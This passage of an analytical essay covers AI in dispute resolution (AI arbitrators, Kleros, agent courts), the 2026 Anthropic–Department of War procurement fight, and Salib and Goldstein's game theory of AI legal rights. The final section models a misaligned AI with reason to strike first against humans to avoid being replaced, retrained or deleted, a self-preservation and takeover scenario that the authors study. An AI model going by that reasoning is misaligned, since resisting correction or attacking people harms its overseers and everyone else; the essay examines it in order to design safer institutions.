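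The simulation's resemblance to Hobbes's argument is a reason for caution, because the language model had almost certainly learned from texts about Hobbes and the designers had made submission one of the available moves. If the agents had been able to form a league or hire an arbitrator, they might have done so instead. The simulation also provides little evidence about courts, because the sovereign did not judge disputes in any serious sense.

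No one seems to have closely replicated *Artificial Leviathan* with newer models. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) describes a related simulation in which agents shared a resource, such as a fishing lake, and had to avoid exhausting it. All but the most capable models failed, and even the best one sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Whether simulated agents reach a stable order evidently depends a good deal on the model and the rules of the game, so *Artificial Leviathan* is best treated as an early demonstration.

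### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, which has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, offers an AI arbitrator only for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties have to opt in.

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the procedure. The claimant uploads its documents, the other side responds, and the association assigns a human arbitrator. Either party may object to that arbitrator. The software summarises the case and the parties check the summary. Once the arbitrator confirms the structure of the analysis, the software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues the award. The association trained the system on more than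 1,500 earlier construction awards.

In the association's own early tests, this reduced costs by at least 35 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent. Much of the process still runs at human speed, and the AI judge that Hammond imagines would save far more time.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that every award is the human arbitrator's. But the parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rethought it or merely signed it. A busy arbitrator may be tempted to sign a polished draft. The association could reduce that worry by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome the AI drafted.

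The launch announcement gave no caseload. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), a short article written with AI assistance, mentions a "first official case" by March 2026, which is weak evidence of a slow start. In May, Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reported that the association planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute later in the year. It considered the tool unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts.

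The American Arbitration Association (2026) has also announced a simulator that shows one party how an arbitrator might decide its case, without binding anyone. The simulator could affect more disputes than the AI arbitrator does, because parties who can predict the result often settle.

### The Quebec award and the limits of delegation

On 22 April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award in a case about how far arbitrators may rely on AI. A housing provider had claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for accommodation between 2019 and 2021. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice came three years after the dispute arose and the contract allowed 90 days. According to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*, his award cited an article that nobody could trace, four judgments that do not exist and a real judgment that was irrelevant.

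Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had chosen an arbitrator for his expertise and were entitled to expect him to use it personally. By handing part of the decision to software, the arbitrator had broken the procedure they agreed on. His mistakes of law were not the ground for annulment. Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) explains that Sheehan held that a court cannot intervene just because an arbitrator gets the law wrong. The court weighed the nature of the breach, its effect on the integrity of the proceedings and its impact on the award, according to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*, so one false citation would not necessarily be enough to annul an award.

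A comment under Droit-inc's article, signed with the arbitrator's name, disputes the court's account. It says that he wrote the whole award himself and completed his reasoning before the references were added. If that is true, AI contributed references but did not decide the case, though a court would struggle to tell that from the finished award.

Sheehan's reasoning starts from what the parties agreed to, so it doesn't settle whether they could knowingly agree to let AI decide. Losing parties will probably test this. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, from Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the New York lawyer Omer Er warns that a loser could attack even an award reviewed by a human, by alleging that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. He wants arbitration bodies to disclose how much AI contributed.

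Quebec's public judges now face tighter limits on using AI than private arbitrators elsewhere. *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge had issued a decision citing invented cases, and the province's courts responded by jointly adopting guidelines (Canadian Press, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, 2026). Judges may use AI to correct or translate text they have written, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft reasons (Lee, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, 2026). Posner thinks AI could spread in private arbitration before it does in courts. If courts elsewhere copy Quebec and arbitrators do not, arbitration may become cheaper while litigation does not, and some disputes would move to arbitration because of the courts' own policy.

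### The claim that arbitration will outcompete courts

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, predict an "Arbitration State", in which private adjudication gradually outcompetes the courts and leaves the government with much less to do. Two of them built Arbitrus.ai, which they say performs as well as human arbitrators and costs a flat $10,000 instead of $100,000.

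Their evidence is a test on 100 hypothetical cases, in which they found no invented sources, no incomplete responses and two sources that did not support the text. They were testing their own product, which is not ideal. Even if they marked it fairly, finding no invented sources in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. At that rate, tens of millions of the "billions of private trials" that Gandall and colleagues imagine would involve invented sources.

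They would eventually like a system that tells people in advance whether an act is lawful and then rules the same way afterwards, which would make rulings about as predictable as they could be. Arbitrus.ai does not offer advance rulings, because American law forbids partiality in an arbitrator and nobody knows whether giving one party an advance ruling would count as partiality.

That obstacle shows how much the Arbitration State would depend on the ordinary state. Gandall and colleagues base their plan on the Federal Arbitration Act, the US statute that makes written agreements to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable". Congress could amend it to exclude awards by AI, and courts would then not have to enforce Arbitrus.ai's decisions. Even if AI arbitrators settled many disputes, they would be using authority that the state had delegated and could withdraw.

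### Platforms and paid juries

Online marketplaces settle far more disputes. Colin Rule, who designed eBay's dispute system, has said that it handles about 60 million disputes a year and that software resolves most of them. The buyer and seller answer set questions, and the software suggests a solution. If they still disagree, eBay decides. It can enforce its decisions by refunding buyers and suspending sellers' accounts. This meets part of the second test of erosion, since a seller who resists may suffer a penalty that no judge approved. But the seller can usually still sue, and most of the disputes involve sums too small for a court to have heard them anyway.

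Kleros, a service that has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018, uses paid human juries instead of company staff to settle disputes. Anyone who wants to serve locks up some of the service's tokens, and software draws jurors at random, favouring those who lock up more. Jurors look at the evidence and vote. Those who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the others lose some of their tokens. The losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury, which increases from three people to seven and then to 15.

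As a hypothetical example of the incentive, suppose a juror gains $15 if he votes with the majority and loses $30 if he does not. If reading the file lets him match the majority nine times out of ten, he can expect to earn 0.9 × $15 − 0.1 × $30, or $10.50. If he guesses and matches it half the time, he can expect to lose $7.50. Reading is therefore worth $18 to him, which might pay for checking whether a logo matches its description but not for studying a thousand-page building contract.

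Kleros pays jurors for predicting how other jurors will vote, in the hope that the truth is the easiest answer to predict. If most jurors consulted the same chatbot, its answer might be easier to predict than the truth. The chatbot would then in effect decide disputes, although nobody had chosen to give it that role.

Many of the disputes that Kleros has handled concern whether an entry belongs on an online list, and these need no help from the state. In one case, a dispute over a lease, a Mexican arbitrator incorporated a Kleros jury's decision into his own award, which a Mexican court enforced in 2021. The jury's vote gained legal force only through arbitration, which the state already recognised.

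### Courts for software agents

AI agents began making blockchain payments to one another in late 2024, and several designers want to create courts for them. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes juries modelled on Kleros that would work at machine speed, along with insurance and rulings that would still apply when an agent moves to another platform. Each agent would have a permanent identity that its owner could not transfer or discard, which is meant to stop owners from escaping an agent's bad record by replacing the agent.

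Chaffer and colleagues compare AI agents to ships. Maritime law lets a claimant proceed against the vessel itself when its owners are far away or unknown. But a ship is valuable and sits in a harbour, where a court can hold it. A permanent identity shows which agent did the damage but gives a court nothing to seize, so an agent with an empty account could still ignore a judgment. Chaffer and colleagues note that the person behind the agent may be liable under existing law for choosing or supervising it carelessly.

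The services and proposals differ most in what would make a loser comply.

| System | Status | Who decides | What makes the loser comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Arbitration Association | In use for some construction cases | A human, with an AI draft | State courts |
| Arbitrus.ai | On offer; makers report a test on invented cases | AI | State courts |
| eBay | In use | Software, then staff | Control of refunds and accounts |
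| Kleros | In use | Paid human jurors | Money or tokens held in advance |
| Chaffer and colleagues | Proposal | Juries modelled on Kleros | Permanent identity, deposits and insurance |

### A $10,000 dispute between two purchasing agents

Suppose a café chain's AI agent orders $10,000 worth of espresso machines from a supplier's agent. The café's agent reports that the machines have the wrong voltage, and the supplier's agent replies that they match the order. Under current law, the dispute is between the two companies, because their agents cannot sue or own money.

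If the café has paid and sues for a refund, it relies on the state throughout. A court can rule against the supplier even if the supplier ignores the summons. If the supplier then refuses to pay, the court can order the supplier's bank to hand over the money or send an officer to seize the supplier's goods. If all the supplier's assets are abroad, the café has to ask a foreign court to recognise the judgment, and there may be no treaty requiring it to. The café could easily spend more than $10,000 on lawyers before it learned whether the foreign court would recognise the judgment.

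If the contract has an arbitration clause, the state might never hear of the dispute. If the supplier loses and pays, no official takes part. If it refuses, the café takes the award to a court, which can reject it only on narrow grounds, such as that the arbitrator was partial or exceeded his powers. Otherwise, the same bank and officer enforce it. Arbitration has an advantage if the supplier's assets are abroad. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce across borders than court judgments because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958 and agreed to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions.

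The fees are still a problem. Gandall and colleagues calculate that an efficient human arbitrator charging $500 an hour would need 21 hours for a small case. The total of $10,500 is more than the $10,000 the machines cost. The flat fee they advertise for Arbitrus.ai would use up the whole $10,000, although they also say it could handle a small case for about half the human price.

Now suppose the café's agent places the $10,000 in escrow before the machines leave the warehouse, and software will release it to whichever company wins a vote by a private jury. Nobody has to enforce the verdict, and it doesn't matter where the loser keeps its other assets. But the café can't use the money in the meantime. If it could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere, a 60-day wait costs it about $164, plus the jurors' fees.

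The jury can award only the money held in escrow. If the faulty machines close several cafés for a week and cost the buyer $40,000 in lost sales, the jury can return $10,000, and the buyer needs a court for the rest. If the supplier wants its machines back, software cannot collect them. If the supplier bribed the jurors, the buyer could sue it for fraud, but only if the buyer knew which company was behind the agent and could find it.

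In all three versions, a claim for injury still needs the state. Suppose one of the machines bursts and scalds a barista. She did not agree to the arbitration clause or the escrow, and her claim could be worth many times the price of the machines. She needs someone who can compel the supplier to answer her claim, but private judges have authority only over parties who agree to it. If the supplier's assets are abroad, she has the café's original problem, and she has no arbitration award that the New York Convention would help her enforce. A state can reduce that problem by requiring importers or suppliers to carry insurance with a company inside its borders. It can also prosecute if someone's negligence was criminal.

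### Whether settling disputes at scale requires a bureaucracy

Kleros and the designs modelled on it are supposed to settle disputes without officials. In the draft paper *No Mods, No Masters*, the American law professors Sobel and Grimmelmann (2025) doubt that this can last. They argue that content moderation, the removal of posts and users from a website, is mostly a way of settling disputes between users. As a community grows, it has more disputes and needs more people to decide them. Those people need written rules and supervisors to keep their decisions consistent, so the community ends up with a bureaucracy even if its founders set out to avoid one.

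Sobel and Grimmelmann argue that large communities face strong pressure to adopt bureaucracy, a weaker claim than Weber's view that it is the most efficient form of administration. Facebook is one of their examples. An early employee remembered its policy as taking down anything that made you feel bad in your gut, which was workable for a small team of similar young people in California. As the company added moderators in Hyderabad and elsewhere, its guidance grew into long, detailed rules. By 2024 its parent company reported about 15,000 content reviewers. Parler, a social network that promised not to censor lawful speech, was soon removing pornography, rudeness and insults to Parler. Sobel and Grimmelmann compare this pattern to the way crustaceans have independently evolved the shape of a crab at least five times.

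Most of this evidence comes from companies, which have revenue to protect and can afford staff. Wikipedia is a harder test because volunteers run it, and it seems to support the same conclusion. Its editors have no managers, yet they have written a large body of policy, given special powers to a class of administrators and set up an elected Arbitration Committee.

Facebook needed detailed rules partly because thousands of people with different backgrounds had to reach the same answer. AI gives critics a better reply, because one model could hear every case and might therefore apply a loose standard evenly without a rulebook or layers of supervisors. GPT-5's perfect record in *Silicon Formalism* gives this reply some support, since it was as consistent under the loose standard as under the rigid rule, but the test covered only one narrow legal question. Purushothama and colleagues found that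 models were much less stable in how they read legal language. A court that relied on such a model would need rules for how to question it and someone to hear complaints about its answers.

Even if a model were perfectly consistent, people would still have to choose it, decide when to replace it and take responsibility for its mistakes. The American Arbitration Association already has a committee to oversee its AI, and Kleros's token holders vote on how its courts operate. AI could therefore remove most of the clerks from a private court while leaving a small group in charge. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about automated armies applies to that group too, because a few people are easier to bribe or replace than thousands. Sobel and Grimmelmann quote the economist Paul Romer, who once promoted new cities with their own rules but came to suspect that some people who talk of escaping government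 want "a new government in which I get to be dictator".

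## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Private arbitrators work under rules that the state sets and can change, but in 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US government to its own rule about the use of force. The company refused to let the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and kill targets without a human. The department responded by excluding Anthropic from its supply chain.

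### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited the two uses. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that this agreement kept both prohibitions.

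The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to learn of it some other way and then sue or stop supplying new models.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon by itself. He also argued that lawful uses might include what most people would call mass surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Until recently it had too few analysts to study more than a small number of people this way,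 but AI could do it for everyone.

According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. If so, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use AI. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security,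 while the second implied that Claude was essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, while accepting that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. That evening OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

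### Two designations, two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either power, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a deal.

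Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
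| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Designation struck down | Designation still in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not given the company a chance to respond first. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults, but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin left the department free to buy its AI from other companies.

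Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, replies in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The worry does not depend on Anthropic being hostile, because a commander has a problem whenever software does not carry out an order in battle.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, took a similar view and in April refused to suspend the second designation. According to MeriTalk, it reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. In September, the court upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as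 Anthropic does, could count as manipulating the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly objected to a possible military operation. In Lin's earlier account, the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem, while Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under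 this statute too.

The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October brief that no company can promise to develop AI safely if the department may respond to any safeguard it dislikes with a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

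Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court does not seem to have announced a decision by December. Meanwhile, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but they may use it elsewhere, and the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

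Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company forbids the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. The restriction he described is much broader than the two in Lin's account of the negotiations.

### Thompson and Smith on the state's power

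The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks Anthropic misjudged its position. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If AI will be that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that decides how it may be used is building a power base that could rival the US military. He thinks no state would tolerate this, so either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

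This is mainly a prediction about what people with guns will do, and Thompson calls it "basic and brutal". He also wants new laws and better oversight to deal with surveillance, rather than an executive's conscience, because unlike Amodei, Congress and the president answer to voters.

Thompson's strongest premise is conditional, since he agrees that current models do not rival an army. A better reply to him is that a refusal to sell is a "veto" only if the buyer has no other supplier. Anthropic did not try to stop the department from using another company's AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. Thompson could respond that the government would have no other supplier in Cotra's scenario, where one company is far ahead.

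The economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, reaches the same conclusion by reasoning from the state's monopoly on force. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that a state cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. If frontier AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, he thinks no state will leave it under private control. In his view, the developer must then either submit or try to overthrow the state.

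But private companies already build tanks and missiles under government licence, and some of them employ people who could misuse what they build. The state keeps its monopoly by controlling who may possess and use the weapons, without needing to own the factory. Smith's other question, why nobody regulates AI agents as weapons, points to the same solution. He imagines an angry teenager who tells an agent to design a lethal virus and have a laboratory post him a sample. Smith suspects that governments will act only after such an attack. He also sees a difficulty in that people can kill with cars too, and governments allow cars because the economy needs them.

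The comparison with weapons fits the teenager better than it fits the contract dispute. Anthropic was trying to keep its product out of certain weapons, and it never claimed a right to use force or authorise others to use it.

### Ball and Ackerman on who should control AI

Ball agrees with part of the government's case. In an essay that Noahpinion quotes, he writes that it "does not sound right" for companies to limit how the military uses technology, and that the department was probably unwise to accept such limits. He thinks the department should have cancelled the contract and explained why. Instead it threatened to ruin a company for refusing its terms, which Ball regards as an attack on private property and perhaps on free speech.

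He also questions the phrase "all lawful use". On EconTalk he said that missile contracts contain no such clause, and that in practice the clause lets the administration decide what is lawful until a court stops it. He also fears damage abroad, where customers trust American technology companies partly because they do not see them as arms of the state, the way many see Chinese ones.

Ball's strongest premise is that a government's right to choose its suppliers does not include a right to destroy the ones it rejects. The most direct reply is that the designation still in force falls well short of destroying Anthropic, because it covers only work for one department and other customers can keep using Claude. However, Hegseth's original order was much broader, and a court blocked it. Ball was judging what the government tried to do, much of which Lin later found illegal. OpenAI, where Ball now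 works, gained from Anthropic's exclusion, but he made this argument in March, when he was at the Foundation for American Innovation.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman distrusts the companies more than Ball does. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He objects to a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, regulators would intervene under the bill only when a model risked killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. His best argument is that the public cannot see inside the companies, so when their researchers warn of extinction, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger is real or the warnings are meant to impress investors.

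Inspectors with a legal right to enter the companies could also give the public that information without nationalisation. Nationalisation would put the most capable models under the same executive that a federal judge found had punished a critic. Anyone who fears the kind of coup Forethought describes would want strong limits on the president's control of the models before supporting nationalisation. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, also expects nationalisation if AI companies take people's jobs and refuse to help the military, but he means this as a warning to the industry.

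Much of the four writers' apparent disagreement disappears once these claims are separated. Thompson could be right that states will seize any technology that threatens them, and Ball could still be right that such a seizure would damage the constitution. They still disagree about whether an elected government's authority over war extends to a supplier that wants to leave.

### What each side could make the other do

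The government never got Anthropic to drop its two prohibitions. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then chose to exclude the company instead. Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Refusing was still expensive. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it, and one large partner moved a government project to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Hegseth's original order might have done more damage, because the company rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts. A smaller firm might have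 given in before any judge heard its case, and outsiders might not have known.

The government also depended on Anthropic. Ball says that Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems when the dispute began, and the president, though angry, allowed six months to remove it. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, although Michael says it no longer uses them for "war activities". In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had started to deploy Mythos.

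OpenAI's agreement suggests that the department needed a capable developer, but not Anthropic in particular. Cotra thinks a government is fairly safe in this situation. The dispute would have been a harder test if every leading company had refused the same uses.

OpenAI's terms also show that a limit in software can be stronger than one in a contract, which soldiers can more easily ignore. As Ball described the agreement in March, OpenAI planned to train its model to recognise and refuse requests for domestic mass surveillance. If the agreement works this way, the department accepted a restriction from OpenAI that could interfere with an operation more directly than Anthropic's prohibitions could. The appeals court's reasoning about Claude would then seem to apply to OpenAI's model as well.

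Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to shift the power to refuse from soldiers to engineers and technicians. Anthropic's refusal is an early example of a company using that power, and the September ruling lets the government treat such a refusal as a security risk. A company's refusal deserves less respect than a conscript's, since it may also protect profits or a brand, but companies may be among the few still able to refuse if machines replace soldiers.

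Anthropic took its complaint to the state's own courts, and nothing in the dispute amounted to rival force. The government obeyed Lin's order for more than five months while arguing that she was wrong. Thompson's view that might makes right does not explain that restraint very well, though the government might have found it harder to obey if the military had had no other supplier. A government that controlled its judges could have settled the dispute in a day. Nobody thinks the models involved could defeat an army, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether a developer could one day overpower a state.

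### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had banned the company. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

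The administration had therefore used its procurement powers against a company that limited what the military could do with AI, then settled for companies' promises about how they would control AI themselves. Smith had instead asked for AI to be licensed and monitored as a dangerous product. Promises may have been the quickest thing the government could get, and an auditor could give officials information they lack. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, so the government would still need a statute, or its power as a customer, to enforce it.

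## Whether AI systems should have property, contract and tort rights

The White House accord depends on companies keeping their promises, and even a binding law would work mainly by punishing people and companies. A fine would not deter an AI system that acted on its own goals, because the system owns nothing and its owner is already free to delete it. Some writers therefore propose giving capable AI systems private-law rights (to own property, make contracts and sue for injury), so that they would have property they could lose by breaking the law.

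*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the most detailed case for giving AI systems these rights. Because Salib and Goldstein aim to keep people safe, their argument requires only that AI systems have goals and respond to incentives, not that they be conscious or able to suffer.

### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals differ at least partly from what people want and that can plan around what others will do. The systems are also moderately powerful, meaning that people cannot reliably control them but could still defeat them in a war.

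Under present law, an AI system would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80 per cent. If the system resisted, the police, and if necessary the army, would help the company. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to act before the company tried to replace it.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between two players, humans and AI, who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other player from pursuing its goals. Humans could attack by shutting down or retraining the AI, for example. Both players have reason to make an attack final, because an opponent who survived could strike back. In each cell of the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

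| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is a dominant strategy for the AI because it is better whatever the humans do. The same is true for the humans, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had left each other alone.

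The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein base that order on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that war destroys some of those resources, that striking first is better than defending, and that two attacks destroy more than one does. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The most doubtful assumption is that an AI would gain more by destroying humans than by ignoring them. An AI that wiped out the people who run its power stations and chip factories might soon be worse off, and then attacking would not be its dominant strategy.

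A law against attacking would not deter the AI in this game. Salib and Goldstein point out that the AI already expects to be deleted, so a court has nothing worse to threaten it with.

### Why a right not to be deleted falls short

People who worry that AI systems might suffer have proposed rights against the worst treatment, such as a right not to be deleted without good reason. Salib and Goldstein test whether such a right would also keep humans safe. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they could no longer destroy it at will. In their model, if the AI obeys, its payoff is now 1,500 and the humans' is 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, so it does better to obey. The humans also do better than if they left the AI alone, which would get them 3,000.

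This peace lasts only while humans exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

The arrangement is also fragile, because a small change in a guess about the costs of war can make it impossible. Suppose an attack on a player who doesn't fight back is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI must receive more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement. Together they need more than 4,000, but there is only 3,999 to share.

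The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Every improvement in its treatment requires humans to give something up, so a later government might repeal the right. And if humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they might attack while they could still win.

### How repeated trade changes the game

Trade differs from kind treatment because both sides gain from it. But a buyer who has the goods is tempted not to pay, and a seller who has the money is tempted not to deliver. Salib and Goldstein give each sale these payoffs:

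| | Without a court | With a court that enforces contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One keeps it and the other cheats | 0 for the honest party, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Neither keeps it | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a court, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so nobody makes the deal. A court makes the cheat pay damages, which reduces his payoff from 5 to 2, and both sides then do best by keeping the bargain. At present, an AI system cannot sue someone who breaks a promise to it, and its owner can take whatever it earns.

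With contract rights, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for its own purposes. One such trade is worth far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack happens only once, while trade can go on. At 3 a time, 1,667 trades bring in 5,001, and every further trade adds to the advantage. The large game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
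|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With these rights, attacking is no longer the dominant strategy in the model, because trading is the better reply to a partner who trades. Attacking is still the better reply to an attacker, with a payoff of 1,000 rather than zero. Mutual trade and mutual attack are therefore both stable, so rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

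For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late. Paying AI systems for work while people are still strong enough to take it for nothing would show that people intend to cooperate later.

### How long trade has to last

The figure of 1,667 trades does not account for people valuing future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would in general only raise the number of trades required. That is true only if future gains are valued nearly as much as present ones. Suppose each trade has a one in 1,000 chance of being the last. The expected total from trading is then 3 × 1,000, or 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better no matter how many trades the parties hope to make. Trading is better only if the chance is below six in 10,000.

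If humans and AI systems made thousands of trades a day, the risk of each could easily be that small. The important factor is how long both sides expect to remain useful to each other. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it earned from trade beforehand. A real attacker would probably keep computers it had already bought, so only the prospect of future trade would restrain it.

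Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation also requires that neither side knows when trade will end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, neither would then have future trade to protect, and each might try to attack just before the other. An AI that could predict when human work would become worthless would know roughly when trade would end.

They also cite evidence that trade between human groups discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Peace also makes trade easier, so most of these studies cannot show that trade caused the peace. The randomised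 trial avoids this problem, but it measured votes, not violence. All of this evidence is about groups of people, who could expect to keep needing each other's work.

### The rights they would grant and withhold

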